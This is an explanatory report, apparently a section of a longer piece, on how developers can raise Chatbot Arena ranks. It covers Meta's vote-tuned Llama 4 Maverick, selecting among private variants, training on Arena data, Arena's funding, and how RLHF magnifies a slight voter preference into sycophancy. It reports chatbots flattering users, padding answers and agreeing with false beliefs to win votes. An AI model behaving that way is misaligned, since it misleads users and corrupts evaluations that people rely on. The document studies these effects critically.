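Tests like these give each model a single sycophancy score, but an operator can't simply add that score to the regression. The score is the same in all of a model's battles, so the operator can't estimate its coefficient from the votes, for the same reason it couldn't separate Flatterer's strength from its flattery. It would have to estimate the coefficient from battles with randomly added praise, which may not affect votes the way agreeing with a mistake does. Alternatively, it could leave the rating alone and publish the sycophancy score beside it. A buyer choosing between two models seven points apart could then see which one gives in when a user insists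 on something false.

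## Has a developer built a model to win votes?

Yes, Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to win votes on Arena. In April 2025 it advertised that version's score but released a different version to the public. The tuned version ranked second and the public one 32nd. Meta's chief executive later confirmed the tuning. There is much less evidence about other developers.

### A score from a different model

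Meta announced its Llama 4 models in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) on 5 April and released two of them for download that day. One was Maverick, which Meta described as its workhorse for general chat. Meta promised a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and supported this with a score of 1417 on LMArena, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Meta disclosed in the same sentence that the score belonged to "an experimental chat version". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta described this version as optimised for "conversationality". A reader skimming the announcement would still have assumed that the Maverick on offer was the one in second place.

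People soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on Arena than elsewhere. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called the Arena version's character "juvenile" in *Llama 4* (2025) but found the released model smart and reasonable in tone. He thought the chatty version that won over Arena's voters had hurt the launch, because it was the easiest one to find and talk to.

In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena responded that Meta's "interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to test the downloadable version.

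### What the answers looked like

The released battles included the prompts, the answers and the votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental model consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. A reader commenting on AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's blog complained that nearly every reply opened with "That's a very insightful question!" or something similar. The reader also described replies of over 1,000 words to simple questions, full of pointless numbered lists and lame jokes.

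The irritated blog comment is weak evidence, but Findeis and colleagues later compared the two models more systematically. They took the experimental model's published answers and had the released Maverick answer the same prompts. A Gemini model then judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the experimental version showed more of the trait, minus the share in which the released version did.

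| Trait | Score for the experimental version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | +0.97 |
| More bold and italics | +0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | +0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | +0.95 |
| More personal pronouns ("I", "we", "you") | +0.94 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

A score of +0.95 for enthusiasm means that the experimental version was more enthusiastic in at least 95% of pairs, so its enthusiasm can't have depended much on what the user asked. Enthusiasm isn't the same as praise, though. The scores fit the reader's description of the model's manner but don't confirm that it complimented nearly every question. The judge was a language model and may have misread some pairs, but random mistakes would have pulled these scores toward zero.

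The table also shows how tuning can turn voters' mild preference into a model's constant habit. In Arena votes from the summer of 2024, Findeis and colleagues gave verbosity a score of only +0.16, meaning that the wordier answer won somewhat more battles than it lost. But training a model only to win could still make it wordy every time, because each wordy answer is slightly more likely to win. The same applies to compliments, if voters like them at all.

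In an example from Surge AI, the tuned Maverick answered "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emoji. Surge criticises it for avoiding the question, which is a little unfair because a chatbot without access to a clock can't know the time. But a good answer would have said that in one sentence. The emoji may not have helped it win votes, because LMArena estimated that same month that emoji had almost no effect on them.

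Complimenting a question is a fairly shallow kind of flattery. Approving a retirement plan that ignored inflation would do the user more harm, and these results don't show whether the experimental Maverick would have done that too.

### How much did the tuning help?

By 12 April LMArena had tested the unmodified Maverick, and it ranked 32nd. The Decoder pointed out that the differences in score between models were often marginal, so the gap in quality was smaller than thirty places suggests. In the same ranking, Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 placed above Anthropic's popular Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, a fall from second to 32nd is hard to attribute to chance.

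Comparing the two Maverick entries is close to a natural experiment, because the main known difference between them was the tuning. It is therefore better evidence that a developer can raise a model's rank by changing its behaviour than any comparison between two companies' models. But part of the experimental version's gain may have come from answers that really were more helpful. Meta's announcement didn't explain how the company had tuned that version, and outsiders couldn't download it to test its maths or coding.

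Length and formatting can't easily explain the whole gain. With style control, which corrects for both, The Decoder found that the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. The comparison is rough, since the released version might also have moved under style control. But if voters had been responding mainly to long answers and bold text, the experimental version should have fallen much further. LMArena's trial correction for tone also lowered its rank. Nobody has worked out how much length, formatting and tone each contributed.

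This result raises doubts about style control. Meta had tuned a model to please voters, in a style that people could recognise at a glance, and the model still ranked in the top five after the correction.

### Meta's explanation

Meta could reasonably argue that it hadn't broken Arena's rules. According to heise online, Arena didn't specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had entered this one as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Meta told The Verge that it was experimenting with many versions, including this chat-optimised one. But people couldn't tell from the word "experimental" that the model differed from the one they could download, because many companies would use the same word for an early release of the same model.

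Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, also faced a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained its models on the questions used in standard tests. The Decoder reported that he called this "simply not true" and attributed the models' uneven quality to services that were still setting them up. His denial does not rule out tuning for Arena, because Arena has no answer key to memorise and a developer can tune a model for its voters without training on any test.

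Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the fullest account in a podcast interview, *Mark Zuckerberg*. When Patel pointed out that the released Maverick was only 35th on Arena, Zuckerberg replied that it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had "no tuning for that at all". His account is probably true, although he had an obvious motive to explain away a low rank. It is embarrassing for Meta to admit that the score in its own launch announcement came from special tuning, and the admission fits both LMArena's statement and the published battles.

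It is harder to check whether the released version also had such tuning. Meta said in its announcement that the last stage of Maverick's training included direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Meta didn't explain who or what picked the better answers, or by what standard. So the released model had learned from preferences of some kind, even if Meta wasn't aiming at Arena.

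Zuckerberg's comments in the interview suggest why Meta kept the tuned version back, though he didn't explain it directly. He said that Arena and similar benchmarks often test uses that differ from how ordinary people use Meta's products, and that optimising too much for them had "led us astray". He said it hadn't produced the best product, the most usage or the best feedback in Meta AI, the company's assistant.

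If that is right, it counts against the view that competition for rank will make everyday chatbots more flattering. A company with hundreds of millions of users can see whether they come back, and it would lose more from annoying them than it would gain from a higher place on Arena. But Zuckerberg gave no figures and didn't mention trying the experimental Maverick on Meta AI's users. Meta's preferred measure was also based on what people say they want and what they choose to use. It covers longer use than a single Arena vote, but it could still favor flattery, since people can enjoy being flattered for months.

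### Arena's new rules

In its April statement, LMArena promised to update its policies. Arena now lets a developer publish a model's score before general release only if the developer confirms in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested. The developer must also commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can evaluate it again.

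Under these rules, Meta couldn't have used the experimental Maverick's score in the same way. But the rules only require the ranked model to match the public one. A developer can still train a model to win votes and test private variants before choosing one, as Meta did with 27 before releasing Llama 4. It could also meet the requirement by selling access to a vote-winning chat model alongside a more sober one for businesses.

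The change makes the leaderboard a more accurate guide to released models, but it also makes it more likely that a model tuned for votes will reach the public. In 2025, Meta showed the gushing version of Maverick only to Arena's voters, and people who downloaded Maverick got a calmer, more concise model. Under the new rule, a developer who wants that rank has to release the model that earned it.

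### Are other developers doing the same?

Many people in the field suspect that developers have built models to win votes. Lambert wrote that "many open models" had maximised their Arena scores while ruining their performance on skills such as maths and code. Lambert didn't name the models, which makes the claim harder to test.

In the post *llama does not look good 4 anything*, Mowshowitz writes that Meta would be "far from the only ones" to treat Arena as a target, and suggests that this explains much of the rise in new models' ratings. The Decoder also thought it likely that other developers used similar strategies. Both may well be right, since all developers have the same incentive and Zuckerberg described the tuning as easy, but neither offers direct evidence. Rising ratings aren't direct evidence either, because a model that gives better answers will also win more votes.

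A model's style is slightly better evidence, though you can't infer a developer's intentions from it. xAI's Grok 3 and the experimental Maverick both dropped in the rankings when LMArena adjusted for tone. xAI may have tuned Grok 3 for Arena, or it may only have wanted a chatbot with a strong personality.

Inferring from a low rank that a developer didn't tune a model for votes has the same weakness. Zuckerberg called Claude 3.7 Sonnet a great model and noted that it wasn't near the top of Arena. Its rank would be expected if Anthropic hadn't tuned it for votes, but Anthropic might equally have tried and failed. Zuckerberg at least explicitly denied tuning the released Maverick for votes, although Meta had just tuned another version for the leaderboard.

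An earlier Meta model, Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, is the most interesting unproven case. It did about as well on Arena as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, even though both beat it on traditional tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. *VibeCheck* (2024), which introduced a method for finding differences in manner between models, analysed Llama's battles against those two. Voters tended to prefer answers that used humour, used formatting to emphasise key points and said less about ethics, and Llama's answers had all these traits.

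This is good evidence that Llama 3's manner suited Arena's voters and may have helped it keep up with stronger models, but poor evidence that Meta designed it that way for the leaderboard. A company building an assistant for WhatsApp and Instagram might want a funny, relaxed chatbot anyway. But unlike the experimental Maverick, this was a model that anyone could download, so the public got the style that voters liked.

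## How far can private testing and extra data raise a score?

If a developer tests many identical copies of a model and publishes only the best result, luck alone can add roughly 10 to 25 rating points, which fade as new votes arrive. Choosing among variants that differ can add more, and that gain lasts. Training on Arena's conversations may raise a score further, but the best-known experiment on this used an AI judge instead of human voters.

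### The case against Arena

The public argument over private testing began in April 2025, the same month as the Maverick affair. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. They combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 battles from the live site, including the models' replies about their identity.

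"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on Arena between January and March 2025. Meta tested its models shortly before releasing Llama 4, and it had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. Reka, a startup, had one, and academic labs had none. By mid-2025 LMArena had run more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 evaluations of public models.

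Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began investigating because Cohere's Aya Expanse seemed to appear in too few battles. Their interest is a good reason to check the argument carefully. LMArena also had an interest, since it was becoming a company that same month and needs large developers to take part.

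In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied having a secret rule for unreleased models. It said that its policy on them had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

Each side is partly right. LMSYS's (2024) policy let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and receive the results privately. But it didn't mention testing several variants of one model, which is what lets a developer choose the one that scores highest. In mid-2025, LMArena added a sentence to its *Chatbot Arena Policy* that explicitly allows every developer to test several variants.

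### How much is luck worth?

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing many variants, but their paper reports the result inconsistently: about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the original simulation drew numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. In LMArena's own simulation, which started from real Arena data, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

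A short calculation supports LMArena's figure. Suppose a developer enters 50 identical copies of a model, and each gets 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Each copy should win half its votes, but chance makes the share vary, with a standard error of 0.91 percentage points. Near an even split, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the standard error of each rating is:

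$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{347}{\sqrt{3000}} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}$$

Here *n* is the number of votes. The highest of 50 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the best copy should score about 14 points too high. Ties reduce the noise because they count as half a win for each side. If a third of battles were ties, the gain would fall to about 12 points, close to LMArena's figure of 11.

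The table repeats the calculation for other cases, ignoring ties. It shows how many points the best copy gains by luck.

| Identical copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

LMArena called such boosts "minimal". That is fair for the board as a whole but not for the top, where only 15 points separated first place from tenth in September 2026. Arena now requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, though it typically collects more. At that minimum, even the best of ten identical copies would gain 17 points.

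LMArena argues more convincingly that the advantage doesn't last. If Arena combines the test votes with new ones, a lucky 14-point advantage shrinks to 7 points after another 3,000 votes and to less than 2 after another 27,000. If it counts only the new votes, the advantage disappears at once. A developer may already have advertised the lucky score by then, but the new votes correct the ranking.

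Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference in quality. But the researchers' concern was that a developer who sees both scores can publish the higher one. With margins that wide, publishing the higher of two scores from identical copies gains about 6 points on average.

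Luck matters less on leaderboards that give every model the same fixed questions, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) estimated that 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar the variants are. On Arena, different voters judge each model on different prompts, so chance affects even identical copies' scores almost independently.

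### Can near-copies help without private testing?

A developer can also benefit from luck by entering several nearly identical models on the public leaderboard. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the standard Bradley-Terry ranking rewards this. The proof makes assumptions favourable to Arena, including that people vote exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. It also assumes that developers want to have the top-ranked model in some category, such as all models or all open ones.

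Adding a copy gives the developer another chance at a lucky score, because the copy collects its own votes. It also gives every other model a new opponent, which can push their estimated ratings up or down. The proof shows that this effect on ratings becomes small when there are many models and many votes. The extra chance then outweighs it, as long as the model has a real chance of coming first but isn't certain to.

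In the simplest case, ten developers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has five of the fourteen models, and its chance rises to 36%.

The researchers then simulated votes using Arena's published ratings from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. A single extra copy lifted some models by seven places or more. The largest gains were on the boards for expert questions, coding and longer conversations, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. Gains were much smaller on the main text board, which has more votes. The best models gained little on any board, partly because they had few places left to climb. Near-copies therefore help most in the crowded middle of a ranking and do little to explain which model comes first.

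Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each developer must rank its own models. If a model then outscored one that its developer had ranked above it, Arena would lower the first model's score to match the second's.

For example, suppose two identical copies happen to score 1510 and 1498. Under the current method, the developer's best score is 1510. Under the proposed one, it depends on which copy the developer named as its best:

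| Copy the developer ranked first | Its score | Corrected score of the other copy | Developer's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that scored 1510 | 1510 | 1498 | 1510 |
| The one that scored 1498 | 1498 | 1498 | 1498 |

The developer can't know in advance which copy will score higher, so it gets each score half the time. Its average is 1504, the same as it could expect from a single copy. Arena wouldn't need to know which models were copies. In the simulations, the remedy removed nearly all the benefit of copying. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers made moderate mistakes in ranking their own models.

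The remedy has weaknesses. A developer might rank an open model above a slightly better closed one, so that an unlucky score for the closed model couldn't lower the open model's position on the board for open models. The remedy would also need more work to suit a live leaderboard, where developers add and remove models over time.

Hays and colleagues suggest private testing for developers who don't know which of their models is best. They point out that luck in those tests can't raise the released model's score if Arena discards the test votes and scores the model only on new ones. But a developer who uses private tests to choose a model is still selecting the one voters like most.

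### What if the variants really differ?

LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes luck from choosing among variants with different true scores. It defends choosing among such variants as "part of a benchmark's job". The leaderboard does help a developer find a better product when the winning variant is more accurate than the others, but if voters reward flattery, it can instead lead the developer to a more flattering one. New votes won't remove the gain from flattery, because new voters will probably like it too.

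Singh and colleagues tested two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B that Cohere had picked as strong final candidates in its own evaluations. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Given the margins of error, that 38-point gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce, so part of it probably came from voters preferring the higher-scoring version.

According to the paper, developers often finish training with several candidates of similar overall quality, each better at different tasks. They may then choose which one to release because it has a clear lead on a leaderboard. Arena's voters can therefore influence a chatbot's manner even if its developer never trains on their votes.

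The gain from choosing among different variants combines skill at pleasing voters with luck. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings, *σ* the standard error from the limited number of votes, and *m* how far the best of the batch usually stands above the average, in standard deviations. If both the true ratings and the errors follow bell curves, then:

$$\text{lasting gain} = \frac{m\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{gain from luck} = \frac{m\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

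Suppose a developer tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, so *m* is about 2 and *σ* is 6.3 points. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will appear about 24 points better than the average variant. About 17 of those points are real and 7 are luck. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the real gain rises to 38 points and the part due to luck falls to 4. Nobody outside Meta knows how much its 27 variants differed, so we can't use these numbers to work out how much Meta gained.

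If flattery accounts for a quarter of the variation in the true ratings and is unrelated to the rest, about 4 of the 17 lasting points in the 10-point example would come from flattery. The chosen variant would be about 0.8 standard deviations more flattering than the average one, even if no one at the company asked for flattery or noticed it.

In this example, three-quarters of the lasting gain comes from other qualities, which could include accuracy. On HUMAINE, a one-standard-deviation change in substance affected votes about twice as much as the same change in flattery. However, variants of the same base model may differ less in knowledge than in manner. If so, manner would affect the choice between them more than it affects the choice between two companies' models. Testing this would require the rejected variants' answers, which developers don't publish.

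### Who gets Arena's data?

Every battle also gives developers information about what Arena's visitors ask. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt the model receives, but a developer whose model runs on another company's servers may have to rely on public datasets or request a sample. Extra variants bring in more prompts. Cohere's share, for example, rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

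Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, based on how many battles their models had played. A single model from each company appeared in as many as 34% of battles on its busiest day, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience.

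LMArena also complained that the paper put the share of open models at only 8.8%, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about which models count as open. In the published paper, 41 fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, and another 83 models that anyone can download under more restrictive terms received 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. But the larger category includes models from Meta and Google, so the total doesn't show that small developers received much data.

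Recent prompts could help a developer prepare for future battles because some recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% if close paraphrases are included.

### Does training on that data raise a score?

To measure the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model. All three received the same amount of training, but the share of examples from Arena battles was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's usual mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

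The researchers tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

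The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is a relative gain of 112%. If human voters had made the same choices as GPT-4o, the rise would be worth about 204 rating points, far more than anyone could gain from luck in private testing. Scores on MMLU barely changed, so the model hadn't become more knowledgeable in general. It may still have become more useful in conversation, which MMLU doesn't measure.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show that the model would have risen on Arena. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. The correlation is a reasonable defence, but a test can match Arena's order for ordinary models and still exaggerate the progress of a model trained on prompts very similar to those in the test.

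The judge, GPT-4o, may also have favored answers that sounded like its own. In October 2026 Arena reported that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose them. GPT-4o wasn't judging its own answers here, but if the Arena examples included answers from OpenAI's models, training on them could have made the Cohere model sound more like GPT-4o.

Arena has since supplied evidence from human voters, though for images instead of chat. That same month, Arena announced that its researchers had trained FLUX.2-dev, an image generator, on 5 million Arena votes and had also rewarded it for meeting written criteria. The model reached second place on the live text-to-image board, where people vote. Because the training combined both kinds of reward, the result doesn't show how much the votes contributed. Still, it makes Singh and colleagues' general claim, that Arena's data can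 help a model climb Arena's rankings, much more plausible than it was in 2025.

Neither experiment measured flattery. ArenaHard consists of demanding problems, and the Cohere model may have improved mainly by training on similar ones. An established chatbot has probably already trained on plenty of them and would gain much less than 204 points.

### Which recommendations did Arena adopt?

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena has clearly adopted one of them and part of another.

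| Recommendation | Arena's policy in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Developers receive private results and can withdraw a model during testing. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. The only limit is the site's capacity. |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | Not adopted. The policy sets no such shares. |
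| Choose models for battles more fairly | Partly adopted. Public models typically have equal chances, but Arena can make exceptions. |
| List every retired model | Adopted. Arena has kept a public list since June 2025. |

The last recommendation came from the paper's finding that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena had listed only 47 as retired. Dropping models can distort rankings when visitors' questions change. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final order, because its old results no longer reflected what people were asking.

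LMArena defended publishing scores only for released models, saying that people can try those models and check the results. The public therefore never learns how the rejected variants scored. Once LMArena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or prevent the score from appearing.

On 18 September 2025, Arena also introduced a rule of its own, which labels the score of any privately tested model "preliminary" after release until the model has "enough" new votes. LMArena had promised in its reply to mark scores as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The rule it introduced covers more models but is less specific about the number of votes. In July 2026, Arena went further and recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four specialised boards using only votes from 1 July onward.

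Arena has weakened its promises about sharing data. From July 2025, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that others could reproduce it. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promised only "a fraction" of the data it collects.

Arena has also strengthened its defences against dishonest voting. It uses the bot checks and logins described in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), and it filters out votes from people with abnormal voting patterns.

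The "preliminary" label addresses luck, which new votes would have corrected anyway, but not a developer's choice of the most likeable of 27 variants. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers how many variants they tried, which would at least show how much choice they had. Publishing the rejected variants' scores with a sample of their answers would go further, because outsiders could then check whether the winner was the most accurate or the most flattering.

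## Why is rank worth chasing, and how do votes reach the models people use?

Developers compete for rank because it brings publicity and may impress investors and buyers, though whether it brings in customers is much less clear. Votes can also affect a released model directly, when a developer trains on them. Training can turn a slight preference in the votes into a strong habit in the model, whether that preference is for agreement or for accuracy.

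### Does a higher rank bring in customers?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The Next Web (2026) had reported in January that AI companies also consult the rankings before making product decisions. Arena also influences funding and publicity, according to TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*.

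All this is good evidence that companies care about rank, but it doesn't show that rank wins them business. The most relevant data come from *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026), which matched Arena's ratings with traffic from January 2025 to September 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the traffic, measured in tokens.

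Rank may have attracted some of those users, but a simpler explanation is that better models get both more votes and more use. The top ten models were within 26 points of each other in November, so a result for a 150-point band gives little evidence about whether first place attracts more users than tenth. Traffic also became more evenly spread over the period, which you would not expect if most users picked the leader.

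*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier work for the more direct claim that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, but that correlation could have the same explanation.

*The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer scientists about how they use leaderboards. All eight distrusted the rankings but still used them to narrow their options, and colleagues influenced their choice of model more than the rankings did. Eight experts can't represent buyers in general, but their answers suggest that a high rank can get a model onto a shortlist without deciding the final choice.

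A better test would compare models with almost identical ratings, where chance largely decides which one ranks higher. If the higher-ranked model then gained users faster, rank itself would be the likely reason. Still, developers may chase rank whether or not it attracts users, as long as they or their investors believe it does.

### Who pays Arena?

Arena earns its money from companies it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, which gives model makers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. The Next Web reported that annualised revenue, which projects the current pace of sales over a year, reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so the income could fall quickly if they lost interest.

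Roof and Drew list OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as Arena customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. In October 2026 investors put another $200 million into the company, valuing it at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

The software engineer Sean Goedecke raised a concern about Arena's conflict of interest soon after the release of Llama 4, before Arena had a paid product. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, he argued that Arena relied on close relationships with AI companies to get early access to their models, so it had no incentive to expose a company that cheated. He had no evidence that any company was cheating, but pointed out that it would be easy. Companies run their own models for Arena, so one of them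 could pass copies of its answers to bots, which would then know which side to vote for.

Companies can also influence benchmarks in quiet, legal ways. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a simple model in which each company can put effort into shifting a benchmark's weights toward tasks it is good at. In the model, companies benefit more from this effort when scores matter more and when the benchmark's designers are easier to influence. On Arena, a large customer might argue for a new category that suits its models, or against a style correction that would lower their scores.

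On a more favourable reading, somebody has to pay for independent testing, and selling evaluations is better than relying on one sponsor. Midha (2025), in *Investing in LMArena*, argues that businesses won't rely on AI systems that only their creators have evaluated. Midha's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in Arena, but the argument is sensible. Arena's customers also compete with each other, so if it favoured one, the others would have good reason to leave.

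When Arena launched the service, it promised to stay neutral. LMArena's *New Product* said that Arena would evaluate all models with the same method, whether commercial, open or unreleased, and would reserve a sizeable share of battles for public and open models. Arena also promised to keep key datasets public and offer nonprofits flexible prices. It has since become less willing to share its data, but that isn't evidence that it has favoured a customer.

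Even if Arena treated every developer identically, it could still encourage all of them to please its voters, including by flattering them. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares Arena to Nielsen, which measures television audiences. Nielsen can treat every broadcaster fairly, and its ratings can still encourage all of them to air whatever viewers like.

Arena sells developers feedback as well as scores. LMArena said in *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026) that AI developers need "actionable feedback on how to improve their models". Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said that it competes "for the same dollar" as Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor, which sell human feedback for refining models. So Arena's income depends partly on helping developers make models that people prefer.

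### How training can magnify a slight preference

Developers commonly train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which the chatbot learns to write answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model learns from people's choices between answers, which may come from paid raters, a company's own users or a leaderboard. The mathematics is the same for all three sources, though outsiders can't tell how much the largest developers rely on Arena's votes.

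Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They assume that training succeeds perfectly at a standard goal, which is to earn high scores without moving too far from the original model. The chance of each answer then changes like this:

$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{\beta r}$$

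Here *r* is the answer's score from the reward model and *β* is the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the developer pushes for high scores. Now divide the possible answers into those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it. The odds that the chatbot agrees become:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{average of } e^{\beta r} \text{ among agreeing answers}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta r} \text{ among correcting answers}}$$

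Agreement increases whenever the top of that fraction is larger than the bottom. Under light pressure, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average score. Under heavy pressure, a few answers with very high scores can dominate the average, so agreement may increase even if correcting answers usually score better.

Suppose the agreeing answer has odds of 1.12 to one of being chosen, which matches the slight preference for flattery on HUMAINE. People then choose it about 53% of the time, and a reward model that fits their choices will score agreeing answers higher by ln(1.12), or 0.113. If the answers' scores don't differ for any other reason, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.12<sup>*β*</sup>. The table shows how often the chatbot agrees after training, given how often it agreed before.

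| Optimisation pressure (*β*) | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 11% |
| 5 | 64% | 16% |
| 10 | 76% | 26% |
| 20 | 91% | 52% |

At a pressure of 1, a chatbot that started out agreeing half the time agrees about as often as people preferred agreement. At a pressure of 20, it agrees nine times out of ten, although people's preference hasn't changed. This happens because training favors whatever scores higher, even by a small margin, rather than copying the mix of answers people chose. Choosing the best of many private variants has a similar effect.

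The same pressure changes a chatbot less if it almost never agrees with false beliefs to begin with, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its knowledge is largely protected.

The example leaves out accuracy, which people also reward. If being correct multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.28, the agreeing answer's odds against the correct one are 1.12 ÷ 1.28, or 0.875 to one. At a pressure of 10, a chatbot that initially agreed with the false belief 50% of the time would end up agreeing only 21% of the time. Training magnifies whichever preference is stronger, so whether RLHF makes a chatbot more honest or more sycophantic can depend on whether people notice its mistakes.

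### Which choices teach a reward model to favour agreement?

A reward model can learn whether to prefer agreement or correction only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such comparison, Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that people choose the agreeing answer, and then they calculate the mean. If the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices correctly, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when this mean is above zero.

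That isn't the same as asking which kind of answer wins more often. Suppose agreeing answers have a 56% chance of winning in nine comparisons out of ten, but only a 5% chance in the tenth, where the falsehood is glaring. They win 50.9% of the votes overall. The average is nevertheless negative:

$$0.9 \times \ln\frac{0.56}{0.44} + 0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx -0.08$$

A few strong rejections can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for answers that agree with the voter. This is encouraging for anyone who trains on votes, as long as voters catch the worst errors.

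Shapira and colleagues also suspect, though they didn't test it, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question judges the answers. That person may believe the mistake in the question and so prefer the answer that repeats it, while an independent rater is less likely to hold the same false belief. If they're right, this would be a problem for Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions.

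### Testing the theory on reward models

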